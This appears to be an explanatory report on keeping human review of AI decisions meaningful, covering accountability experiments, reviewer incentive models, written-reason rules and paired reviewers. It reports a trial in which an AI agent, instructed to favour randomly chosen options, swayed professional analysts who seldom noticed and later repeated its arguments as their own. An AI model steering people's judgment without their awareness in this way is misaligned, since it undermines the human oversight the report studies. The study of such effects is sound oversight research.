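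Thinking about more of the evidence can also make judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had 160 students make predictions about strangers, such as a student's average grade. Some participants knew only that the student studied 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read that he played tennis a few times a month or described himself as cheerful, details that earlier participants had rated as useless for predicting grades. These details pulled predictions toward the middle, more so among participants who expected to justify their answers. Accountable participants also made more use of relevant extra information, so accountability made them use more of what they read but no better at judging what was relevant.

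An insurance doctor could make the same mistake. If she expects questions, she may read the whole file and then let irrelevant details, such as a missed appointment or an old sports injury, make her less sure of what the one decisive test result shows. She would have considered more evidence, but her decision might depend less on whether the AI is right.

Another problem is that accountability can push people toward whichever way of deciding their bosses are likely to favour. *Do the Right Thing*, a study in the journal Marketing Science, found this among employees of several advertising agencies, rather than among students in a laboratory. The employees first judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Accountable employees in the research and client departments gave the data more weight than their unaccountable colleagues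 did, but those in the creative departments gave it less.

Accountability also made these professionals more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. That differs from Tetlock and Kim's result, perhaps because the advertising staff knew fairly well what would satisfy their superiors. Encouragingly, accountable participants relied more on their own judgment when the data were a poor guide. But a reviewer's confidence may reflect only how accountable she feels, so managers can't take it as proof that she has checked the case.

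### When accountability produces self-critical thought

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and set out the conditions under which people are most likely to think hard and criticize their own reasoning. They must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and the audience must be one

- whose views they don't know,
- that cares about accuracy,
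- that cares about how they reached the judgment more than about a particular result,
- that is reasonably well informed, and
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

Meeting all of these at once is hard. In an interview for Beck's *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical. He also warned of a big gap between the laboratory and the real world, where people can influence the audience they answer to.

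Later research supports parts of this account. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, found that accountability has many desirable effects on individual decisions, but cautioned that the findings don't always carry over to public administration. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* cites figures from the same review showing that about 83 percent of this kind of research took place in laboratories and 73 percent used mostly students.

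That second paper adapted Tetlock's 1983 experiment on first impressions for professional regulators, who had to judge a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability led the regulators to take longer and recall the information more accurately, and it protected them from giving too much weight to what they had read last. This is the most useful of the follow-ups because regulators are much more like benefits officers and insurance doctors than students are. However, the regulators saw no AI recommendation. The case was also deliberately ambiguous, so the improvements are mostly in how they worked.

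Ploger (2018) tried to reproduce the effect of an unknown audience directly, with less success. For an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Students who expected to explain themselves to someone whose views they didn't know gave answers that were no more complex than those of anonymous students. They were also significantly more likely to drop out of the experiment. Because students who disliked being questioned could leave, those who stayed may have differed from the anonymous group, so this is only weak evidence against Tetlock's result.

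The dropouts matter too, because Green and colleagues (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, list leaving the situation as a low-effort way of coping with accountability, along with passing the buck and procrastinating. Reviewers usually can't quit over one hard case, but they may be able to send it back to the queue and hope a colleague gets it.

### A manager who wants fast approvals

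Suppose the insurer's medical director praises doctors who clear their queues and emails anyone who overrides the software to ask why. This does make the doctors accountable, but they all know which answer he wants. A doctor can please him and avoid explaining herself by signing a drafted denial, whereas overriding it means answering his email on top of doing the extra work. The earlier experiment on accountability for speed suggests that she will check less, and under Tetlock's theory she may also come to believe the denials are sound.

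If a patient later complains, the doctor has to justify a decision she has already made, and she will tend to look for reasons why the denial was right. The director also wants to hear that it was right, so the review of the complaint may combine the two conditions least likely to expose an error. Asking her to justify more of her decisions to the same director would not fix this.

Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar danger in intelligence agencies, where analysts who are rewarded for satisfying policymakers may adjust their reports to support politicians' flawed views. The political scientist Alexander George proposed a partial remedy called multiple advocacy, in which people from different parts of an organization argue for different options. As Psych Safety notes, George thought it crucial that the top leaders keep their views to themselves. The medical director could avoid saying what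 he thinks about individual treatments, but that would achieve little while he still sends the emails about overrides.

### Prat's wrong kind of transparency

A reviewer may hide a doubt even when her manager has no preference and wants only to know whether she is good at her job. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, a 2005 paper by the economist Andrea Prat, shows how this can happen. In Prat's model, an expert wants to look able, and an employer judges the expert's ability by observing the expert's action, its result, or both. If the employer observes only the action, the expert may ignore useful private information and do whatever an able expert would usually do.

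Some invented numbers show how this works. An AI is right in 90 percent of cases. Half the reviewers are skilled and always read a case correctly. The others are ordinary and misread one case in ten, whether the AI is right or wrong. Neither the reviewers nor the overseer knows who is skilled. A reviewer has a doubt when her own reading contradicts the AI's answer. In 1,000 cases, divided equally between the two kinds of reviewer, this happens:

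| | Skilled (500 cases) | Ordinary (500 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, reviewer has no doubt | 450 | 405 |
| AI right, reviewer has a doubt | 0 | 45 |
| AI wrong, reviewer has a doubt | 50 | 45 |
| AI wrong, reviewer has no doubt | 0 | 5 |

A reviewer who has a doubt can work out how likely the AI is to be wrong. On average, reviewers read 95 percent of cases correctly, so

$$P(\text{AI wrong} \mid \text{doubt}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68$$

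When she doubts a decision, she is right about two times in three, so the organization should want her to override it. If all the reviewers override the decisions they doubt, 50 decisions end up wrong (45 needless overrides and 5 missed errors), compared with 100 if they approve everything.

Now suppose the overseer sees only whether each reviewer agreed with the AI. If reviewers act on their doubts, they will override the AI 140 times and approve its decisions 860 times. Skilled reviewers account for 50 of the overrides and 450 of the approvals. To the overseer, a reviewer who overrides therefore has a 36 percent chance of being skilled, and one who approves has a 52 percent chance. Overriding makes a reviewer look worse because the AI is usually right and ordinary reviewers have more false doubts.

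A reviewer who cares about her reputation will therefore approve the AI's answer even when she thinks it is probably wrong. Her colleagues will reason the same way, and once they all approve everything, the organization makes twice as many wrong decisions as necessary. The overseer also cannot tell which reviewers are skilled, because their records all look the same. Because overrides are now rare, a reviewer who considers one has to worry that the overseer will see it as a sign of poor judgment.

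The reviewer's incentive changes if the overseer also learns who was right, because acting on a doubt then becomes her best way to look skilled. Skilled reviewers make 500 of the 950 right decisions and none of the wrong ones, so the overseer puts her chance of being skilled at 53 percent if she was right and zero if she was wrong. If she has a doubt and overrides, she is right 68 percent of the time, and the overseer's estimate averages 36 percent. If she approves despite the doubt, she is right 32 percent of the time, and the estimate averages 17 percent.

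With these numbers, reviewers will act on their doubts if the overseer learns the right answer in more than about 47 percent of cases, provided the overseer is as likely to learn it after an approval as after an override. This condition fails for loans, because the bank sees how a decision turned out only when its reviewer overrides a refusal. Approving a refusal therefore keeps its favourable 52 percent whether or not the refusal was right, while overriding one still averages 36 percent, so the reviewer will go on hiding her doubts.

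The example depends on the reviewers being very good. If they read only 85 percent of cases correctly on average, they would be right just 39 percent of the time when they doubted the AI's answer. Approving the answer anyway would then usually be the right choice, unless a missed error did much more harm than a needless override.

What an override suggests about a reviewer's skill also depends on what ordinary reviewers get wrong. The experiments on automation bias suggest that many miss errors but rarely raise false alarms. Suppose ordinary reviewers never doubt a sound answer but catch only 10 of the 50 AI errors they see. Skilled reviewers would then make 50 of the 60 overrides, so a reviewer who overrides would look 83 percent likely to be skilled. Reviewers might then override sound answers to impress the overseer. Prat's mechanism is a reason to ask how an overseer interprets an override,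 because reviewers will try to look good under that interpretation.

### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

Prat later tested these ideas with Stephen Hansen and Michael McMahon, using records from the US Federal Reserve. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had long taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes. Most members didn't know that transcripts survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged that the transcripts existed, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers could now compare what members said before and after they learned that outsiders would read their words.

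In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat used software to identify the topics that members discussed. They compared newer members with experienced ones, because simply comparing meetings before and after 1993 would have mixed the effect of publication with the effects of other changes in those years, including changes in the economy. Newer members had less established reputations, so publication should have affected them more.

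Newer members appeared to prepare more, an effect called discipline. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, they covered more topics and referred to data more often. When it discussed where to set interest rates, they seemed to become more cautious, an effect called conformity. They joined less in the back-and-forth, raised fewer topics and spoke more like Greenspan.

To weigh the benefit of preparation against the harm of conformity, the study measured how much a member's choice of topics influenced what others talked about later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the benefit was greater. This doesn't show that the committee set interest rates better, since a speaker can be influential and wrong. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the public from that of colleagues in the room, who could already hear everything before 1993.

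For AI review, the contrast between the two discussions is more useful than the overall balance. Members brought more of their own evidence when describing the economy, but conformed when discussing policy, where Greenspan's preferred course was usually known early. A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation before she opens the file is more like a member in the policy discussion. Greater visibility might lead her to prepare a better explanation for agreeing with the AI. But contradicting a distinguished chairman, as a central banker must, may be much harder than rejecting a denial drafted by an AI.

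### Are workplace audiences ever unknown?

One objection is that, outside the laboratory, people rarely answer to an audience whose views they don't know. Students in Tetlock's experiments expected a single conversation with a stranger, but the insurance doctor has worked for the same medical director for years and knows exactly what he likes. The doctor could also guess the views of a new auditor, who would come from a company that bought the software and wants to get its money's worth.

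The objection is right that reviewers quickly learn an auditor's views, so any permanent auditor will soon be a known audience. Suppose one group of auditors sides with the AI in 90 percent of disputed cases, and a second group of equal size does so in 50 percent. If an auditor sides with the AI in five disputed cases in a row, the doctor can be 95 percent sure that the auditor belongs to the first group.

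But the doctor can know a lot about an auditor without knowing which answer he wants in a particular case. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions include an audience that people believe cares about accuracy. If an auditor is known for reading files closely and has overturned both denials and approvals, she can't easily please him except by getting the case right. An organization can achieve this, but not while a manager's emails or the bonus scheme encourage approval.

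An employer should also find out what its reviewers believe. The research project Accountable Governance has developed a questionnaire using samples that total 2,702 public employees. It measures whether people expect to answer for their decisions, whether they see this as legitimate and whether they think the person judging them has enough expertise. These measures match several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. An employer would need to add a question about whether reviewers can guess the evaluator's answer. It could also show reviewers a few cases and ask them to predict that answer.

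**Rotating auditors** would stop reviewers from learning one person's tastes. If the insurer draws each auditor at random from a mixed pool, the doctor can learn little about the next auditor from five decisions by the last one. Rotation fails if all the auditors share a view, because she will learn that view instead. If they differ too much, she may decide that her results depend on luck, and the audits will lose legitimacy. She might also respond to the conflicting demands by passing difficult cases to someone else.

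**Evaluators who don't see the AI's answer** can't be swayed by it. The Greek teachers moved their grades toward a proposed mark that was wrong, and an auditor who starts from the drafted denial may do the same. If he decides from the patient's records alone, the doctor can't count on pleasing him by agreeing with the software. In the example above, suppose the auditor reads 95 percent of cases correctly and his mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. When she has a doubt, overriding the software will match his answer about 66 percent of the time, and approving its draft will match about 34 percent of the time.

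The insurer would have to score the doctor on how often she agrees with the auditor, and not dismiss their disagreements as the auditor's mistakes. It would also have to pay for two reviews of each audited case. And if the records are wrong, the doctor, the auditor and the AI may all make the same error, which the insurer would count as agreement.

**Evaluators who penalize needless overrides** counter the opposite bias. An auditor who looks only for missed errors is also an audience with known views. He never objects to an override, so the doctor could avoid all criticism by overriding everything. Penalizing both mistakes removes that option, and the insurer doesn't need to set the penalties exactly right. In the same example, 95 of the 140 doubts are correct, so a reviewer who wants to minimize her expected penalty will act on her doubts as long as the penalty for a needless override is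 less than about 2.1 times the penalty for a missed error. When she has no doubt, the AI is wrong in only 5 of 860 cases, so she will approve unless the penalty for a missed error is more than 171 times the penalty for a needless override. Between these limits, her best policy is to follow her own reading of the case.

To apply both penalties, the auditor has to look at a mix of cases. He would miss the errors she approved if he looked only at overrides, and the sound denials she overturned if he looked only at complaints from patients.

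## Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons

An auditor who checks a closed case can see that the insurance doctor signed the denial, but not why. Employers often try to fix this by making reviewers write down their reasons, which is a form of process accountability. The insurer could ask for a reason with every decision, or only when the doctor overrides the software. It could also make her record her own judgment before the software shows its answer. These rules give her very different incentives.

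### Why asking for reasons only for overrides favours agreement

Requiring doctors to write down their reasons only when they override the software makes disagreeing with it more work than agreeing. The rule does keep the number of notes small, because overrides are rare, and each note may help the software's developers find where it goes wrong.

Suppose again that the doctor expects to pay $f$ for a wrong decision made by following the software and $o$ for a wrong override, and that writing a note costs her $w$ in time and trouble. If only overrides need a note, overriding costs her less than signing when the probability $p$ that the software is wrong satisfies

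$$p > \frac{o+w}{o+f}$$

If both penalties are 100 and writing the note burdens her as much as a penalty of 20, she should override only when she is more than 60 percent sure that the software is wrong. If she has to write an equally long note whether or not she overrides, the threshold falls back to 50 percent.

The burden of writing a note matters much more when errors are seldom discovered. If only 5 percent of wrongful denials lead to an appeal, a penalty of 100 for a discovered error becomes an expected penalty of 5. A purely selfish doctor would then sign a denial she knows is wrong to avoid writing a note that she finds as burdensome as a penalty of 6.

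Catalonia's prison service has a rule with a similar effect. Its RisCanvi system rates inmates' risk of reoffending, and an official validates or modifies each rating. A modified rating also needs a second person's approval, according to Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They cite figures showing that officials disagree with the algorithm in only 3.2 percent of cases, although fewer than one in five of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The extra approval may not be why officials disagree so rarely. Most of the ratings could be sensible, and an inmate can be a high risk and still not reoffend.

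Requiring reasons for every decision removes this bias but takes far more time. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials, and writing a two-minute note for each would have taken 10,000 hours. If an insurer required reasons without giving reviewers more time, it would mostly get pasted text.

### The antibiotics trial

The strongest field evidence for written reasons comes from a medical trial that did not involve AI, published by Meeker and colleagues in JAMA in 2016. They wanted to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. Earlier campaigns had mostly taught the guidelines, assuming clinicians didn't know them. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, argues that teaching may achieve little if clinicians already know the guidelines, and that social pressure might work better.

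The trial covered 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, as EBSCO's *Behavioral Interventions Help Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections* explains. The researchers randomized whole practices, and each practice received none, one, two or all three of these interventions:

- **Written justification.** A clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections had to type a reason into the patient's record.
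- **Peer comparison.** Clinicians received emails comparing their share of inappropriate prescriptions with that of the top performers.
- **Suggested alternatives.** The record system warned against antibiotics and offered other treatments.

The review *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how the justification prompt worked in a related pilot trial. The prompt told clinicians that colleagues would be able to see their reason in the record. If they typed nothing, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If they cancelled the order, they didn't have to give a reason.

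The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits that didn't warrant them. Most of the figures are from MDedge's *behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, and those for suggested alternatives are from Balbi's *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*.

| Intervention | At the start | After 18 months | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
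| None | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11 |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 |
| Suggested alternatives | 22% | 6% | 16 |

Requiring written justification reduced inappropriate prescribing by about 7 percentage points more than doing nothing, and ranking prescribers against their peers reduced it by about 5 points more. Both effects were statistically significant, but the effect of suggesting alternatives was not. The difference between justification and ranking is small, so the trial is poor evidence that writing reasons works better than being ranked.

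Because the control group also fell by 11 points, anyone who introduces such a prompt and looks only at the before and after figures could overestimate its effect. The same caution applies to the pilot. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, Persell and colleagues (2016) report that inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent overall, but they found no significant link between the fall and any of the interventions. The pilot was small, and all the clinicians had completed a training module beforehand.

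Linder and colleagues, from the same team, reported in JAMA in 2017 on the year after the main trial's interventions ended. Their estimates start from slightly different figures. Inappropriate prescribing rose from about 6 to 10 percent in the justification group and from about 5 to 6 percent in the peer comparison group, while it fell from about 14 to 12 percent in the control group. The peer comparison group's rate was still significantly lower than the control group's, but the justification group's was not.

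This suggests that the prompt worked mainly by making antibiotics more trouble to prescribe, and less by changing what clinicians thought of them. That need not be a problem for an insurer, which can leave its prompt on permanently. A permanent prompt could lose its effect, since users of Claude Code became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, but the antibiotic prompt was still working after 18 months.

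### Justifying agreement with an AI

The clinicians had to justify orders that the guidelines already classed as wrong. The extra effort was bound to improve the figures even if nobody thought harder about any patient, because a clinician who cancels such an order just to avoid typing has still made the right decision.

With AI decisions, nobody knows beforehand which answer is wrong. An insurer that asks reviewers for reasons only when they override the software uses almost the same prompt as the antibiotic trial, but here the prompt discourages overrides, including those that would have corrected the software's errors. The trial is therefore evidence against this rule, because the more effective such prompts are, the more good overrides the insurer should expect to lose.

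Asking for reasons only when the doctor agrees with the software would create the opposite problem. If the software is right 95 percent of the time, a doctor could avoid a lot of writing by overturning sound decisions. The insurer can come closer to the conditions of the trial if it knows of a particular kind of case in which agreeing with the software is suspect. For example, if the software often overlooks earlier failed treatments, the insurer could require a written reason whenever a doctor signs a denial for a patient whose records mention such a treatment.

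### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who records her judgment before seeing the software's can't have copied it. Agudo and colleagues tested whether judging first helps when the AI is wrong. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also gave a rating, which fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third.

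About half the participants judged each case themselves, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. The others confirmed or modified the AI's rating first, then gave their own judgment. In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66.2 percent of those who judged first gave the right rating, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw the AI's rating first.

But most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's rating. When participants had to confirm or modify it, 32 of the 74 who had judged first (43.2 percent) chose the right answer, against 34.2 percent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the rest of the first group, 32 hedged by choosing "medium" and only 10 adopted the AI's wrong rating.

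The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer testimony. The AI got three of the cases wrong. With the AI's rating on the screen, 31.3 percent of the participants who had made their own judgment before seeing it were right in all three of those cases, compared with 29.5 percent of those who had not.

The participants were lay people with nothing at stake. Research on judging first is mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one on pretrial risk and one on the ingredients of meals, in which people who judged first did better. In a study of heart-sound diagnosis, judging first did not help.

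An early judgment is useful evidence even if it doesn't improve the final decision. If the doctor writes "approve" and then signs the software's denial, the insurer knows that she changed her mind after seeing the software's answer. It can ask her why or pass the case to someone else. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a human auditor or committee should settle such disagreements.

Two things could spoil this evidence. If the software sends the doctor only proposed denials, she can write "deny" every time without reading anything, so the insurer would have to mix in other cases, as DWP does with its benefit claims. Committing to a verdict early may also make her defend it. The students in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues thought in simpler ways when they had to state a position first. It might be better for the doctor to write down what she found in the records before giving a verdict.

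### Whether written reasons show how people decided

A reviewer may give sincere and sensible reasons that have little to do with what decided the case. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial of this with 50 professional analysts. They spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating whether an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

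The analysts had to make four methodological choices, such as how to measure productivity, where either option was defensible. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each case, but the analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option.

*Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that the analysts in the trial chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When they later had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

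An analyst who has to explain why she chose a statistical method will naturally talk about statistics, and she may have found the agent's argument convincing, so it would be unfair to call her dishonest. But if the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have given her arguments for the other option, and she would probably have written those down instead. Her manager would have read a competent justification in either case, so he could tell that she was able to support the choice but not whether she had made it herself.

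KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 percent of the decisions. Even when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 percent of the time.

The trial overstates the problem in one respect, because the experimenters had told the agent to argue for one side. The analysts also worked with synthetic data in a field that was new to them. Since both options were defensible, the trial doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted an error. But agents also favour some options without being told to. When the agent had no instruction to favour a side, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

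A rule that requires reasons only for the final decision could also miss the choices that mattered most. The coin flip for the recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's four earlier preferences alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

People gave incomplete accounts of their decisions long before AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. The prices swayed the valuations of experienced estate agents as much as those of students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

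### When the AI supplies the reasons

The insurer's software could draft a rationale along with each denial. This may help the doctor, who can check an argument more easily than a verdict alone, but it also gives her an answer if anyone asks why she signed, even if she hasn't checked it.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested the effect of such rationales in a field experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 early-stage innovations should advance in a competition. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation. Compared with recommendations alone, explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but didn't improve their decisions. There were signs that explanations also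 led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether explained recommendations were better than no AI. The conference abstract reports that recommendations with and without explanations both beat unaided screening. According to a later statement of the results, quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only those without explanations improved decisions.

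*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, from the consultancy Okoone, reports that the explanations had their strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection, and that evaluators then turned down more proposals that a panel of four experts would have advanced. The insurance doctor is in a similar position, because she too reads a fluent case for saying no. But the experts' opinion is a less objective standard than a patient's records, and a doctor who can check a rationale against those records may do better than someone guessing which start-up will succeed.

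Making their own decision first may not protect people from a persuasive rationale either. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made a hiring decision on their own, then decided again after seeing the AI's recommendation. Seeing its reasoning made them trust the AI more and rely less on relevant knowledge that only they had.

AI also makes careless reasons harder to spot. A doctor in a hurry used to paste "does not meet criteria" into every file, and an auditor could recognize this as boilerplate because the same words would fit a hundred other patients. A language model can write a different paragraph for each patient in seconds, with the right dates and test results, so an auditor will find plenty of detail whether or not the doctor read the file.

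Banning reviewers from using AI in their notes wouldn't solve this. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) discusses the machine learning conference ICML, which barred some of its reviewers from using language models in 2026. The organizers used hidden prompts to detect violations and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break the rule. Ye objects that detecting AI use doesn't show whether a reviewer could defend the criticisms. A reviewer who submits an AI's objection has done her job if she checked it, but not if she can't evaluate it.

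### Defending a sample of decisions aloud

Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", decisions for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. The insurer could create one by picking a few of each doctor's decisions at random and asking her to defend them in conversation. It would need to pick from all her decisions, because questioning only the overrides would again make it easier to agree with the AI.

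A small sample is enough to expose widespread neglect. Suppose a doctor signs 200 decisions a month, half of them without opening the records, and has to defend five chosen at random. The chance that all five come from the half she read is about 3 percent. Unlike comparing missed errors, this check works even in a month when the software makes no mistakes, because she may be unable to defend a correct decision if she hasn't read the records.

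The conversation should come soon after the decision and without much notice, because a doctor with a week to prepare can read the file for the first time the night before. A doctor who has read the software's rationale closely could also recite it very well. The questions should therefore cover what she would have more trouble explaining, such as why a competent colleague might have approved the treatment, or which finding in the records would have changed her mind. In Anthropic's trial, the agent rarely explained why an expert might choose the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask.

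Ye's position paper reports no experiment, so how well this would work is a guess. The forecasting tournament gives some reason for doubt, because the group that wrote the most persuasive reasons made the least accurate forecasts of the three trained groups. A doctor who never opened the file should fail an oral defence, but one who read it and then abandoned the right answer because of the software's output could easily pass.

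## One reviewer or several

An insurer that doubts one doctor's signature can ask a second doctor to sign. Managers often respond this way, and some in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues requested another review. Two-person checks are also common in industries such as chemicals and nuclear power, although Watson and Sides write in *Check Mate* that people have confidence in them "despite a lack of evidence".

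### What a second signature should add

Suppose one doctor misses 40 percent of the software's errors. If a second doctor is equally good and her misses are independent of the first doctor's, 16 percent of the errors (0.4 × 0.4) will get past both. Adding the second review cuts the number of missed errors by more than half.

Now suppose each doctor relaxes because the other is there, and each misses 65 percent. Together they miss about 42 percent, slightly more than one careful doctor working alone, even though the insurer pays for both. In general, if a lone reviewer misses a share $m$ of errors, a pair does worse than that reviewer once each member misses more than $\sqrt{m}$, which here is about 63 percent.

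Psychologists call this relaxing "social loafing", which means putting less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. Diffusion of responsibility is the related tendency to feel less responsible because other people are responsible too. It is one possible cause of loafing, but people can also loaf because they think their effort won't change the result.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) lists conditions that make loafing worse: nobody can evaluate each person's contribution, the task seems unimportant, a colleague is performing well, or everyone's contribution is the same. Most of these conditions hold when a second doctor checks a competent colleague's approval of output from software that is usually correct.

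Adding still more people can make review less reliable. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan calculated that if each added person made everyone about 15 percent less reliable, crews of two or three would beat a single operator but larger ones could do worse. Suppose a lone reviewer catches 90 percent of errors and everyone loses 15 percentage points for each person added. Two or three reviewers would together catch about 94 percent, but five would catch only 83 percent.

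Even two hard-working doctors can miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. If half the errors are easy to see and each doctor misses 10 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 70 percent, each doctor misses 40 percent overall. Together they miss 25 percent, rather than the 16 percent they would miss if all errors were equally hard to see.

### Pairs who monitor a machine together

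Skitka tested whether a second person helps people catch an automated aid's mistakes. The 144 students in the experiment on training and "Verify" prompts worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the map and gauges while doing two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

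Overall, the students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number, so it helped no more than the "Verify" prompt had.

Two independent monitors should have missed far fewer events than one. If a student alone misses 31 percent of the unannounced events (1.85 of six), both members of an independent pair would miss about 10 percent, or 0.6 events. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, Skitka could easily have missed a small benefit but would very probably have detected a gap that wide. The experiment doesn't show why there was no such gap, because nobody recorded what each student looked at. The co-pilots may have loafed or been busy with their sums.

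*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) directly measured people's checking of automated decisions. In the experiment, 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automated system made 144 decisions. Participants could check each decision by opening two readings, while two other tasks competed for their attention. Some worked alone, while others believed that they shared the monitoring with a partner and that only the team's performance would count.

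People working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions, and people with a partner checked 85 each. Between them, the two partners covered an average of 125 different decisions, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. If each partner had checked as many as the people working alone, and had chosen independently what to check, the pair would have covered about 137. The automated system never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

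In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had participants look for failures alone or in pairs. People in pairs who expected only a team evaluation individually found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. People in pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

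This is encouraging evidence for accountability, because the pairs differed in whether they expected anyone to single out their own work. The feedback came only after the experiment, so they can't have learned from it where to look.

A 25 percent loss doesn't always cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If someone catches 60 percent of errors alone and 45 percent with a partner, an independent pair will still catch about 70 percent. But if someone catches 90 percent alone, the pair will catch about 89 percent after the same loss. A second reviewer therefore helps more when errors are hard to find than when one attentive person would find nearly all of them.

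### Inspecting after someone else

The insurance doctor reviews a case after the software has finished with it, and a second doctor would review it after her, rather than both monitoring a machine at the same time.

The 2023 paper on loafing also reports an experiment in which 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. The students had to move a small window across each blurred picture to see it clearly, so the researchers knew where they looked. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 boards, but it missed five defects on the last 80. Students who inspected after the robot found an average of 3.30 of these five, while those who worked alone found 4.23.

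Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about 90 percent of its surface. They also reported similar effort and felt similarly responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at the boards with less attention. If they are right, an insurer can't detect the problem by logging how long a doctor keeps a file open.

Apart from any loafing, the students who followed the robot may have missed defects because unmarked ones were so rare. People often miss things that they rarely find, even when they work alone. These students had gone through 240 boards without seeing an unmarked defect, while those working alone had been finding defects throughout. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Onnasch predicts that motivation will fall further in long, routine shifts with little feedback, but the experiment lasted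 only about 90 minutes and didn't test this.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports the best results for a second reviewer. Participants searched noisy images resembling mammograms for a rare target, the letter E. In the first experiment, those working in pairs couldn't see their partner's marks. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, and pairs found 71 percent, slightly more than the 64 percent expected from two people working independently.

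In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped appearing. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 against 8.9 seconds), but they didn't find significantly fewer of the unmarked targets. In the last quarter, pairs found 67 percent of the targets, against 36 percent for people working alone.

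These pairs spent about twice as long on each image in total, so the experiments don't show that two people beat one person with twice the time. Cymek also combined the results of people who had worked separately, and the marks that second inspectors saw came from a script. The results therefore can't show what happens when a first reviewer's real mistakes mislead the second.

The inspectors also had only one task, whereas the chemical plant's operators had three. Cymek suggests that a heavier workload may encourage loafing, which makes sense because someone who trusts a partner can spend the time saved on other work. An insurance doctor with a long queue is more like the plant operators than the inspectors.

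### Putting one name on the work

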